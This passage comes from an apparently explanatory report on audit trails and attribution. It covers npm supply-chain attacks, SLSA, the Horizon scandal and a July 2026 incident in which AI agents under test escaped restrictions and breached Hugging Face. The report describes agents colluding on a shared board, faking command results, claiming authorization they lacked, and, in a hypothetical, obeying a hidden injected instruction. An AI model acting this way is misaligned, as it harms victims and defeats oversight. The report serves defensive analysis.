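Signing through Sigstore worked much as it did for Ana's dataset, except that the token identified a workflow. SLSA explains that the attestations correctly listed GitHub's build platform, TanStack's repository, the release workflow and the main branch, so nobody could distinguish them from those on genuine packages. A customer who accepted only packages from that workflow would still have accepted the malicious ones. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) notes that the attacker had not modified the workflow, so reading its code would not have helped either.

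Condition 2 (a valid signature) therefore held, but condition 4 (sole use) did not. For a pipeline, sole use means that only code its owners have approved can sign under its identity. Condition 3 never holds for a pipeline's identity.

An investigator who relied on the attestations might have suspected the wrong people. The attestations pointed to the main branch, where the latest change was a harmless fix that a maintainer had just accepted. The malicious commit was in the attacker's own copy of the repository, under the author name "claude" and an invented email address. TanStack pointed out that this was not Anthropic's Claude. As in the PHP attack, anyone could have typed the name. The workflow's log was better evidence of an intruder, because it showed that the publishing step had never run, even though packages had appeared on npm.

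### SLSA Build levels 2 and 3

Several reports said that the packages had "SLSA Build Level 3" attestations, as if the highest level of the standard had failed to stop the attack. SLSA's Build Track is separate from its Source Track and covers the step from source code to finished package. SLSA's *Build* defines these levels:

| Level | Main requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance for each package | Helps catch mistakes, but is trivial to forge |
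| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Against tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds and keeps signing secrets away from them | Against tampering during the build |

According to SLSA, forging provenance at Level 2 may still be easy for someone who deliberately attacks the build. The level is expected to deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired, but TanStack's attacker was an anonymous outsider.

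According to SLSA, npm's built-in attestations reach only Level 2. That level is useful against impostors, who can't produce an attestation from a repository they don't control. Level 3 also requires isolation, and the attack broke three of its rules:

- One build must not be able to put false entries in a cache that another build uses.
- A build must not be able to reach the platform's secrets, such as the signing key.
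- One build must not be able to influence the environment of a later one.

SLSA's *Producing artifacts* requires a build to give the same output with or without the cache, which is a simple test of the first rule. TanStack's release would have failed this test, because a build without the cache would have been clean.

SLSA's argument about the cache is convincing, though SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard. The second rule applies less clearly here. TanStack had deliberately given the release workflow permission to request a token, because trusted publishing requires one, so the malware took a credential that the workflow was supposed to have. The project could have kept the token out of the malware's reach by moving publishing to a separate job that runs none of the project's code.

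The dispute also shows that a valid attestation doesn't prove which level the build platform meets. An AI company that requires Level 3 from a supplier has to find out how the supplier's platform isolates its builds, because checking the signature doesn't show this.

### Trusting the platform instead of the developer

SLSA acknowledges that even perfect isolation has limits, because Level 3 ensures only that a well-intentioned build runs securely. If Jia Tan had built XZ on a Level 3 platform, the platform would have compiled whatever Tan had committed, then signed an accurate record of the build. SLSA also doesn't cover the setting that let strangers' code run at TanStack, and an attacker could use the same mistake to steal other credentials without touching a release.

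According to SLSA, isolation also shifts users' trust from each developer who can influence the build, at Level 2, to the platform, at Level 3. A project on GitHub can reach Level 3 by using a shared workflow instead of writing its own, but users then have to trust whoever controls that workflow. SLSA includes people and organizations in its definition of a platform, and notes that a platform's administrators may be able to tamper with builds.

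This would be a good trade for TanStack, because GitHub's administrators have little reason to attack its packages. But an AI company that runs its own training cluster employs the administrators. Isolation could protect its models from malware on Ana's laptop, but not from insiders on the infrastructure team.

### A stolen employee account at Red Hat

Three weeks after the TanStack attack, someone used a stolen personal GitHub account to publish malicious npm packages from the software company Red Hat. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) says that malware in an extension for the code editor VS Code had compromised the account. The attacker put malicious code into 32 packages, which Red Hat used to build the interface of a web console. None of them went into a released product. Wiz's *Miasma* (2026) reports that the account belonged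 to a Red Hat employee.

The project protected its main branch, so the attacker could not push there without review. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), a preliminary analysis by BoostSecurity, reports that the attacker instead created short-lived branches containing a counterfeit workflow with the filename npm expected. npm accepted the packages this workflow published because its trusted publishing checks the repository and the workflow's filename but not the branch.

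These attestations were also valid, but unlike TanStack's, they contained a visible clue. One of them lists the branch "oidc-61fff775", which existed for about a second. A user who accepted only packages built from the main branch would have rejected this one, but most users check only that a package came from the right repository.

| | TanStack | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen identity | The release workflow's | An employee's GitHub account |
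| Way in | A stranger's pull request | Malware in a code editor extension |
| Branch in the attestations | The main branch | A throwaway branch |
| Whom the records could implicate | A maintainer who accepted a harmless fix | The employee |
| Period of misuse | About six minutes of publishing | At least nine and a half hours |

GitHub's activity records correctly showed which account had made the pushes, because they relied on the login and not on the author name. At one point the account pushed to seven branches in four repositories within ten seconds. BoostSecurity took this as a sign of automation, but an insider can also run a script. The malicious extension is better evidence in the employee's favor, and finding such evidence usually requires carefully examining the person's computer.

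The malware alone was not enough to identify the attacker. A group called TeamPCP had published an earlier version for anyone to use, so Wiz could not rule out a copycat.

### Keys that a thief can't copy

A company should keep its most important signing keys where neither a build nor a laptop can read them. The TanStack malware infected two employees' devices at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the affected code repositories included signing certificates for the company's apps. A separate signing service reduces this risk because the build sends it a file's hash and gets back a signature without having access to the private key.

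The service will still sign a poisoned file if a compromised build submits one, so the company also has to protect the build. In June 2026 GitHub restricted the ability of less trusted workflows to change the shared cache. It also changed a standard tool, which by default no longer downloads strangers' code in the most commonly exploited situations.

For people, the strongest protection is a hardware key of the kind described earlier, which signs only when touched. Malware can't copy the key or use it while Ana is asleep. But it can replace the hash just before she touches the device, and most of these devices have no screen where she could notice the swap. The touch limits how many changes an attacker can sign and when, but not what those changes contain. If each of the 84 TanStack versions had needed its own touch and Ana signed 12 changes a day, malware on her laptop would have had to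 hijack every touch for a week.

A hardware key can also protect logins. Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers* explains GitHub's advice to replace one-time codes with WebAuthn, a login standard that works with such keys. A fake website can trick Ana into typing a one-time code and then use it on the real site. With WebAuthn, the device's response is tied to the address of the site she is visiting, so a response to the fake site won't work on the real one.

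Neither method protects a session that is already open on an infected laptop. Some credentials for automated programs also bypass the second login step. The malware in the Red Hat attack was designed to exploit such credentials, according to researchers quoted in Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave*.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen copy, but they are less useful against someone already inside the pipeline. TanStack's first release run started at 19:15:44, and the malware had published its packages by 19:20:39, so even a token that expired after five minutes could have lasted long enough. The attacker needed a new token for the second run, which was easy to get because the cache was still poisoned. At Red Hat, the attacker could get a new token each time through the employee's account.

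### Approvals, rebuilds and alerts

Nobody is there to touch a hardware key when a pipeline publishes a release, so a person has to approve the release in some other way. In May 2026 npm introduced staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. BoostSecurity thinks this would have stopped the automated releases at Red Hat. However, staged publishing is optional and protects only the projects that turn it on.

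The approver should be someone other than the author and use a different device, because malware on a laptop can wait for the owner to log in and then approve a malicious release. The approver also needs a way to judge the packages awaiting approval. A TanStack maintainer who saw 42 packages in the queue after a failed run would have had good reason to refuse, but a single altered package after a successful run would have looked ordinary.

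An approver can compare a package with an independent rebuild, like the one Collin made at XZ, as long as the rebuild doesn't use the original cache. A clean rebuild of a TanStack package would not have contained the 2.3-megabyte malware file.

The easiest useful control for TanStack to add would probably have been an alert for packages published during failed runs. SLSA says this monitoring would have detected the attack within minutes. TanStack had no internal alerts for its releases and learned of the attack from outsiders. It also admitted that it was somewhat lucky, because a more careful attacker would have left the tests intact and might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

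An AI company could look for similar contradictions in its own records, such as a dataset change signed while its author's laptop was switched off. A careful intruder can evade any one of these checks, but has to evade all of them without knowing what they are.

Waiting also helps people who download packages. Since July 2026, GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, has by default waited at least three days before proposing a new release, except for security fixes. A researcher reported the TanStack malware within about half an hour, so a much shorter delay would probably have been enough. OpenAI was already introducing a minimum age for new packages in May, but the two infected devices did not have the setting yet.

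### Recovering after a key theft

Suppose Ana signs 12 changes to the training data each working day. The security team discovers that malware copied her private key 30 working days ago. She has signed 360 changes since then, and the thief may have added others. Every signature is valid, so nobody can separate Ana's changes from the thief's by checking the signatures.

The company first has to disconnect the infected laptop and revoke Ana's logins as well as her signing key. A thief may hold several credentials for the same account, as BoostSecurity suggested might have happened at Red Hat, and malware left on the laptop could capture any replacement. In June 2026 GitHub added a way to revoke all of one user's credentials at once. Ana then needs a new key on a clean device.

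The company must then decide which old signatures to trust. Without trusted timestamps, it can't limit the problem to the last 30 days, because the thief can backdate a poisoned batch. If Ana has used the key for two years, or about 500 working days, all 6,000 of her changes are in doubt.

Timestamps from an independent service rule out backdating, so the company can clear the thief of every change stamped before the theft. A log root that an outside witness recorded before the theft does the same job. These are the numbers if someone spends ten minutes reviewing each change:

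| What the company knows | Changes in doubt | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted timestamps, theft 30 working days ago | 360 | 60 hours |
| Trusted timestamps, theft up to 45 working days ago | 540 | 90 hours |
| No trusted timestamps, two years of signatures | 6,000 | 1,000 hours |

The second row matters because investigators rarely know exactly when a theft happened. Outside researchers saw the malicious activity at Red Hat begin on June 1, but Red Hat later dated the misuse of the account to May 29. Three extra days would add 36 of Ana's changes to check. The safe cutoff is the last date on which investigators can show the thief did not yet have the key, even if it leaves more work to check.

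Other records can help the team rank the 360 changes by suspicion. If Ben approved 300 of them on his own device after reading the data, the team can start with the other 60. His approval is evidence about the content but does not show that Ana wrote it. Some hardware keys count their signatures, and the team could compare such a key's count with the log. A count of 375 against 360 logged changes would mean that the key had made 15 signatures that were not in the log.

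Reviewers should leave the old entries in the log and add new ones. If a change passes, a reviewer can sign a statement containing the hash of the original entry. If it fails, the company removes the data from future training and traces which models have already used it. An outside firm can check the result, which is especially useful if an employee is under suspicion. After the TanStack attack, the software company Grafana Labs hired the security firm Mandiant for an independent audit and gave Mandiant access to its logs, according to the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026).

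Revoking a key can also disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI announced on May 13 that it would replace its app-signing certificates, but waited until June 12 to fully revoke the old macOS certificate. Immediate revocation could have blocked new downloads and first launches of its genuine Mac apps. Meanwhile, it arranged to block new notarizations under the old certificate. Notarization is Apple's check on software from outside its app store, and by default macOS blocks apps that lack it. OpenAI also reviewed the earlier notarizations and found no unexpected ones.

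A training pipeline could have the same problem. If it rejected every signature from Ana's old key, it would refuse any dataset that depended on her work. With trusted timestamps, it could accept her signatures from before the theft and hold the later ones for review.

The date given for the theft can also decide whether Ana takes the blame. If she poisoned a dataset 20 days ago, she could claim that her key was stolen 25 days ago. She might give the same account if she were innocent. The timestamps would confirm when someone signed the change, but investigators would have to search her laptop for evidence of when the malware arrived and whether it could have used her key.

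## When computer records blame the wrong person: the Post Office Horizon scandal

British courts convicted hundreds of people over money that may never have gone missing. Much of the evidence came from Horizon, an accounting system that the Post Office began installing in its branches in late 1999. These cases differ from the attacks described so far, in which someone had deliberately caused harm, even when the records pointed to the wrong person.

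Subpostmasters, who are contractors and not employees, run most of these branches, often alongside a shop. Horizon, which Fujitsu built and operated, recorded every sale, payment and withdrawal and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. Every four or five weeks, the subpostmaster counted the actual cash and stock. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to pay the shortfall, and it prosecuted many people for theft or false accounting.

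A public inquiry chaired by Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that about 1,000 people across the UK were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to Payne (2025), in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*. It also found a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives because of the scandal. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* adds that 50 to 60 prosecutions ended without a conviction and that about 236 people went to prison. Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions by statute in 2024. The total may still grow, because about 100 subpostmasters prosecuted by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) were still waiting for a review of their cases in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’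 as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry devoted its first volume to the human impact and compensation. In mid-2026, Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* said that the rest could not appear before September and would probably be later. The fullest technical findings therefore come from Bates v Post Office, a 2019 High Court case brought by nearly 600 subpostmasters.

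### False shortfalls

In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the judge, Fraser (2019), found that software errors had caused false shortfalls many times. He concluded that the original Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust" and that its online replacement was at first only slightly better. The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence that at least 12 bugs had left lasting errors in branch accounts.

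One bug counted the value of a canceled transaction twice. Suppose a customer withdraws £500 and the subpostmaster then cancels the withdrawal. Horizon should add £500 back to its record of the cash in the till. If it adds £500 twice, the branch appears to be £500 short, although nobody has taken anything.

Another bug, named after the Dalmellington branch in Scotland, went undiscovered for five years and caused an error of about £25,000 in one branch's accounts. The Post Office corrected nearly all the known cases, but its lawyer still described them in court as human error. Fraser disagreed, because the fault was in the system and only looked like a human mistake. Some Fujitsu staff had long known about other faults. In February 2006 one wrote that a problem had "been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks".

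The Post Office's expert thought a serious bug would affect so many branches that somebody would soon notice. Fraser (2019), in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, rejected this as supposition. Some errors appeared only under a rare combination of circumstances, such as a power or network failure at a precise moment, so each subpostmaster could look like an isolated case.

### Changes that Fujitsu staff could make

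Fujitsu's support staff could remotely insert, edit or delete a branch's transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. Fraser found that Fujitsu had tried to keep the extent of these powers from the court until shortly before the trial, and that the Post Office had made misleading public statements about them.

In April 2017, *Database Security in Horizon Online* (Jenkins, 2017), by a Fujitsu engineer, argued that insertions into the original system would have been easy to recognize. Each record included the number of the machine that wrote it, 1 to 31 for a branch counter and 32 to 63 for a data center server. But Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, gave the court a different account, which Fujitsu's witnesses eventually accepted. Horizon's chief architect confirmed that an inserted transaction would look as though the subpostmaster had made it.

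Nobody can now reconstruct how staff used these powers. Fujitsu kept no logs of its most privileged users before 2009. From then until July 2015, the logs recorded when someone had logged in and out but not what they had done. One role allowed its users to do almost anything, and staff used it 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019. Everyone in the support team had this role for many years, although internal documents said they should not have it.

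Jenkins thought investigators could detect improper access by comparing the logins with signed requests for planned work. Fraser found these requests unreliable. Staff had written many of them after the event, and the person who made a request was often responsible for monitoring it.

Fujitsu's staff needed access to repair data, and a faulty repair could have changed a branch's balance even if no one was stealing or framing anyone. Without a record of what the staff did, a subpostmaster could not establish whether this had happened.

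### What the accused could see

Fujitsu also held a detailed record called the audit data, which included the keys pressed at each counter. Fraser called it the best evidence available and could see no good reason not to consult it in a serious dispute. But the Post Office relied mainly on reports from other systems, such as Credence. Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request beyond an annual allowance, and some Post Office documents suggest that the cost discouraged requests.

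Credence and the audit data disagreed about a transaction in Lepton in October 2012. A customer paid a phone bill of £76.09 by withdrawing £80 from a bank account and received £3.91 in change. According to Credence, the subpostmaster had canceled the bill payment. The Post Office demanded the £76.09 from him, and he paid it but denied canceling anything and hired a forensic accountant. Jenkins then checked the audit data, which showed that the subpostmaster had not canceled the payment. Few people would hire an accountant over £76, so similar errors could easily have gone unchallenged.

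Credence also had weak controls. In 2011 the auditors Ernst & Young found that several users, some with shared accounts, could change the design of its reports without a documented request, test or approval. The Post Office used some of those reports as evidence.

Subpostmasters could see even less. They could view their transaction logs for only 42 days, later extended to 60, and print them on long till rolls. They could not look up known faults in Horizon. Fujitsu disclosed about 5,000 of its internal notes on such faults in September 2019, months after the trial ended.

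By design, Horizon also had no way to record a dispute. A subpostmaster could phone a helpline, but had to complete the accounts using Horizon's figures before the branch could trade in the next period. Fraser held that nobody could criticize subpostmasters for "accepting" a figure when they had no alternative.

### What Horizon's signatures covered

Horizon began using digital signatures in 2010. Jenkins explains that each time someone logged in at a counter, the terminal created a new pair of keys. It sent the public key to the data center, which signed the login message with its own key. The terminal then signed every message that could affect the branch's accounts. According to a Fujitsu presentation, it hashed each message with SHA-1, an older hash function, and signed the hash with RSA. The messages also had consecutive numbers, so a missing one would leave a gap. Each night the system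 sealed the day's records.

The original Horizon gave each message only a checksum, a number calculated from its contents to reveal accidental damage. Jenkins acknowledged that a skilled person with access could alter a message and recalculate the checksum. His earlier *Report on Horizon Data Integrity* described a separate seal on the stored audit data. The seal would reveal a later change, but it would also protect any false transaction that a bug or a Fujitsu employee had put into the data before it was sealed.

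The signatures introduced in 2010 had similar limits. A valid signature showed which terminal and login a message came from, but not who was at the counter. If faulty software on the terminal produced a wrong message, the terminal would sign it anyway. Before the nightly seal, an administrator with enough access could in theory replace signed messages, though Jenkins thought this would be very difficult and almost certainly detectable.

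Horizon did not sign the branch accounts. It calculated them from separate copies of the data, so they could be wrong even if every signed message was intact. Jenkins pointed out that somebody could recalculate the accounts from the signed messages and compare the results. This check would have been useful, but it required the audit data that the Post Office was reluctant to request.

| Condition | Original Horizon, to 2010 | Horizon Online, from 2010 |
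|---|---|---|
| Complete record | No logs of privileged users before 2009 | Their logins only, until July 2015 |
| Valid signature | No signatures on messages | Yes, on messages from counters |
| Key bound to a real person | No signing keys | No, only to a login at a terminal |
| Sole use | Fujitsu could insert transactions in the branch's name | Fujitsu could still alter branch data |
| Knowledge | Bugs could create shortfalls without the subpostmaster's knowledge | The same, though less often after 2017 |

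### The presumption that computers work correctly

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on computer evidence to prove that the computer had been operating properly. Computer Weekly reports that the current presumption replaced that section on the recommendation of the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform.

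The presumption saves time when nobody seriously doubts the computer. A defendant can challenge it by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove that it worked, according to EWI, a professional body for expert witnesses. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of faults that subpostmasters needed to do this.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* asked for views on changing the rule. The call for evidence closed in April 2025, but the ministry's page still listed no outcome in September 2026. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that reform is urgent, citing a bug in the courts' own computer system that made evidence disappear or seem lost. Probable Futures, a research project that responded to the ministry, warned that a new rule would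 not be enough unless the people affected had the resources to use it.

According to EWI, the ministry wants any reform to cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. An audit trail could count as either. An entry that lists Ana as the person who changed 250 documents looks like a simple recording, but software assigned her name to it. If the courts treated such entries as mere recordings, Ana would still have to overcome the old presumption, and a company's internal hearing might not even give her the chance to do so.

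### Where the comparison is weak

Many cases against subpostmasters began when the cash they counted did not match the balance calculated by Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, so it was uncertain whether any money was missing. By contrast, if someone has poisoned a dataset, investigators can read the 250 altered documents, and the main dispute is over who altered them and why.

Horizon also did not rely on personal signing keys. If every subpostmaster had signed transactions with a hardware device, Fujitsu's staff could not have inserted a transaction with a valid signature from that device. Personal keys would have given less protection against bugs, because a subpostmaster who entered a transaction correctly could still have signed an incorrect record of it. That record might have been even harder to contest, since engineers have long promoted signatures as something the signer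 cannot deny.

### What a fair case against Ana would require

Before a company uses an audit trail against Ana, it should be able to show that nobody else could act under her name. This rules out shared accounts. Administrators sometimes need to repair an employee's work, but the entry should then name the administrator as well:

```
change          replaced 250 documents
owner           Ana
performed by    Carl, administrator, with signature
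reason          repair after a failed import
```

At the Post Office, the equivalent entry could have named only the owner. Administrators' logs should also record each action, not just logins, and administrators should not be able to edit those logs or be their only reviewers.

Ana should be able to examine the raw entries, not just a summary from the security team. She also needs the administrators' logs and a list of known faults in the logging software. If these contain trade secrets, an outside expert can examine them for her under a confidentiality agreement, at the company's expense. The company should keep the records for as long as it might use them against someone.

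The company also needs to know how often its records are wrong. At the trial, the Post Office's lawyer suggested that a subpostmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to suffer a loss through a Horizon bug. The system had produced about 3 million monthly branch accounts, so even if only one in 10,000 had shown a serious false shortfall, there would have been 300 such shortfalls. Fraser also pointed out that the claimants were not a random sample, since they had come forward because they believed bugs had affected their accounts.

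The same mistake is easy to make with an audit trail. Suppose a company logs 50,000 changes in a year and names the wrong person for five of them, an error rate of 0.01 percent. Investigators then find four harmful changes, and two of them are among those five because an intruder used other people's accounts. Half the accusations would be false. The company should therefore measure the error rate among disputed entries as well as overall. The Post Office had such figures for corrections involving the bank Santander, where 23 percent of the disputed ones had been wrong.

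Somebody other than the accuser should hold a copy of the evidence. The Post Office demanded the money, investigated the shortfalls and brought prosecutions, while relying on Fujitsu to say whether Fujitsu's own system was at fault. If an outside witness holds the log's root hashes, Ana can check that nobody has rewritten the entries. She would also need someone independent to examine the software, because a bug may have written the wrong name in the first place.

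Finally, Ana needs a way to contest the finding before she is punished. The log should show her objection next to the disputed entry, and someone outside her management chain should have the power to overturn the finding. That person should also see similar complaints from other employees, because Ana's denial is much more believable if nine colleagues have already reported that the same import tool puts the wrong name on changes. Fujitsu kept no central count of the bugs that subpostmasters' complaints had uncovered.

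## Who signs when an AI agent makes the change: the OpenAI incident of July 2026

AI agents now do much of the work that an audit trail would credit to engineers. An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, running programs and editing files. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, though about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A person can steer a change with one sentence and never read the result. OpenAI's researchers spend around $600 a day on AI as they hand more of their coding to agents, and some spend over $7,000, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

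Suppose Ana asks an agent to remove duplicate pages from a dataset. The agent prepares a change that deletes 3,812 pages. Ana reads its summary, looks at ten of the pages and signs. The signature is valid, the key is hers and she touched the device herself, but she only weakly meets condition 5, knowing what the change does. If 90 of the deleted pages were not duplicates, a random sample of ten would miss all of them 79 percent of the time.

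Her signature could mean that she wrote the change, read it or asked for it, and the company should record which. The Linux kernel project lets contributors use AI, but only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a patch, and that person must review all the AI's code and take responsibility for it. This rule makes the signature's meaning clear, but the line doesn't show whether the review took place.

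### An intruder that nobody could name

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that a system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company analyzed with its own AI agents in hours instead of days. From the log, the company worked out a timeline and which credentials the intruder had touched. It still did not know which model the attack used or who was running it.

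The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. The agents got past the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI did not realize this at first. On July 17 it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, a security alert on July 19 led its staff to an outside account where the agents had stored files. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, which OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the next day. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the breach. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline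 of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was when OpenAI realized that both companies were investigating the same incident.

It had taken a week from the end of the attack, and the matching clues identified only a company. The credentials would have pointed to innocent people, because they belonged to Hugging Face and its users. The agents had also worked partly from an outside server marked "CyberGym", the name of another security test, and this label misled Hugging Face. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected its attribution on July 30, because an unknown third party had set up the server and given it that name.

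OpenAI had earlier warnings. On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. A second alert on July 5 showed that agents had gained administrator access to an internal system, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not realize that the agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

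### Matching messages to agents

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls Hugging Face's first account the victim's view, which OpenAI completed five days later. At the end of July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted how much the two companies had published. Outsiders had to wait until August 26 to learn what individual agents had done, from OpenAI's report and an investigation by METR and another safety group, Redwood Research.

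The agents had turned an internal store for software packages into a message board. OpenAI had designed the store so that many research jobs logged in with one shared credential, which meant that no job had sole use of it even before any theft. The login could not show which agent had written a message, so investigators had to identify the author from other evidence.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, traced messages on the board to the agents that posted them. They used transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning, its commands and the results. They picked 100 messages at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for the command that posted each one. They found the exact command for 93 messages and the probable agent for another six, but could not explain the last one. The board held about 63,000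 messages, not counting files, so at the same rate about 600 would have no known author.

The result depended heavily on having nearly all the transcripts. On an earlier visit, Wijk and colleagues had only about 285, which OpenAI had selected. They could trace three of 15 sampled messages about the Hugging Face attack, and a more careful search by OpenAI found six. They could later trace so many because OpenAI gave them every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the board.

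| Record | Amount | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's log of the attack | About 17,600 actions | Did not identify the operator |
| Message board | 1.2 million entries, forming over 70,000 messages and files | Agents also communicated elsewhere |
| Agent transcripts | About 1,300 | Most lacked some activity, and about 7 percent contained faked results |

The first figure comes from Hugging Face's later timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, which Willison (2026) called extremely detailed. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company as saying it recovered these actions from the agents' own logs and sorted them into about 6,280 groups.

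The transcripts showed that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95 percent of those involved ran the research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also traced the behavior back into training. It found that an agent had left a note for other agents during a run on May 12, and that serious cases of unauthorized communication had risen sharply over one of the runs that produced the research model.

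### What the records left uncertain

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free AI access. They could not have read all 1,300 transcripts themselves, because many run to millions of tokens. If the average is 5 million tokens, one transcript contains about 3.75 million words, which would take a person 250 hours to read at normal speed. Reading all of them would take about 160 years of full-time work.

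So the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of the material. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had lied. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and had given the change a harmless-looking description about diagnostics. Sol's summary did not make clear that the change was malicious.

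The transcripts had times only for the start and end of each run. Wijk and colleagues estimated the times in between from moments when an agent saw a clock. In a test on known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

At least 96 transcripts contained command results that agents had faked. All the known cases were small, obvious tests, but a more skillful forgery would have been harder to find. Some activity was also missing from the record because a computer had reset or a transcript ended early. OpenAI set the limits of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

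### Agents with signatures of their own

The agents also had trouble telling who had written what. On the morning of July 13, one agent admitted it had accidentally posted under another's name. Some began signing their messages, and by the end of the day 19 agents had published public keys and sent 429 signed messages, less than 1 percent of all messages that week.

But the keys had no certificates, so a signature could not show which agent had sent a message, which person had started that agent, or whether the agent had authority to give orders. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. ITPro reports that others pretended to have received authorization.

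A company that wants agents to sign their changes therefore has to decide whose key they use. There are three main designs:

| Design | Name in the record | Effect of revoking the key | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses Ana's key | Ana | Also stops Ana's own work | Nobody can separate her changes from the agent's |
| The agent has its own key | The agent | Stops only the agent | Nobody is named as responsible |
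| The agent has its own key and a signed delegation | The agent and Ana | Stops only the agent | Somebody has to check the limits and keep the list of tasks honest |

The first option is the easiest to set up, because the agent works inside Ana's account with everything she can access. Ana also loses sole use of the account. If the agent poisons a dataset, she is in the same position as a subpostmaster whose branch records Fujitsu could change.

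If an agent signs with its own key, its work is easy to separate from Ana's, but the record leads to a program that may have stopped running months ago. The company could look up who started the agent, if it kept that information and nobody has edited it since.

A signed delegation puts that information in the audit trail. In the delegation, Ana names the agent, the task, the limits and an expiry time. The company's certificate authority certifies her key, and she certifies the agent's, so the chain has a trusted starting point, which the agents' own scheme lacked.

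### One dataset edit with a delegation

For the duplicate pages, the two entries might look like this:

```
DELEGATION
from            Ana, with signature
to              agent 7f3, public key 52d0...
model           coding model, version 4.1
task            remove duplicate pages
may change      web pages, folder 12
limits          delete up to 5,000, add none
may delegate    no
valid           3 December, 09:00 to 13:00 UTC

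CHANGE
delegation      hash 91be...
old dataset     root b370...
new dataset     root 6c04...
result          3,812 pages deleted
session record  hash e5f8...
signed by       agent 7f3, 10:42 UTC
```

Before the storage system accepts the change, it checks Ana's signature on the delegation and the agent's signature on the change. It confirms that the agent's key is the one Ana named and that the time is before 13:00. Then it runs its own comparison of the two versions of the dataset instead of relying on the agent's figure of 3,812. If the agent had added even one page, or changed anything in folder 13, the system would reject the change.

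The system cannot determine whether the deleted pages were duplicates. To find out, investigators need the session record, which contains Ana's request, the pages the agent read, its commands and their results. Suppose they find that 90 of the deleted pages were unique and all criticized the same company, and that the agent had just read a page with a hidden instruction to delete such criticism. Ana asked the agent to delete only duplicates, so the evidence suggests that whoever wrote the instruction was responsible. Without the record, investigators could mistake the deletion for Ana's own work.

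The hash would protect a faked result as well as a real one, so the company should record the session from outside the computer that the agent controls. The record will continue after 10:42 if the agent keeps working, so the company can hash the record in a chain, put the latest hash in each change and seal the rest of the record when the session ends. A transcript of 5 million tokens takes up about 20 megabytes, which the company can easily afford to store.

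Ana requested the change, so she should not count as the second person when the rule requires two people to approve it. Another agent running the same model should not count either, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents readily helped one another even when this did nothing for their own tasks. Ben therefore still has to approve the deletion.

Agents can also hand work to other agents. In a sample of 30 agents from the message board, nine had received assignments directly or indirectly from a single coordinating agent. If Ana allows such handoffs, each new delegation should include the hash of the one above it and grant no more access or time than that one did. An investigator could then follow the chain back to her.

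### Standards for agent identity

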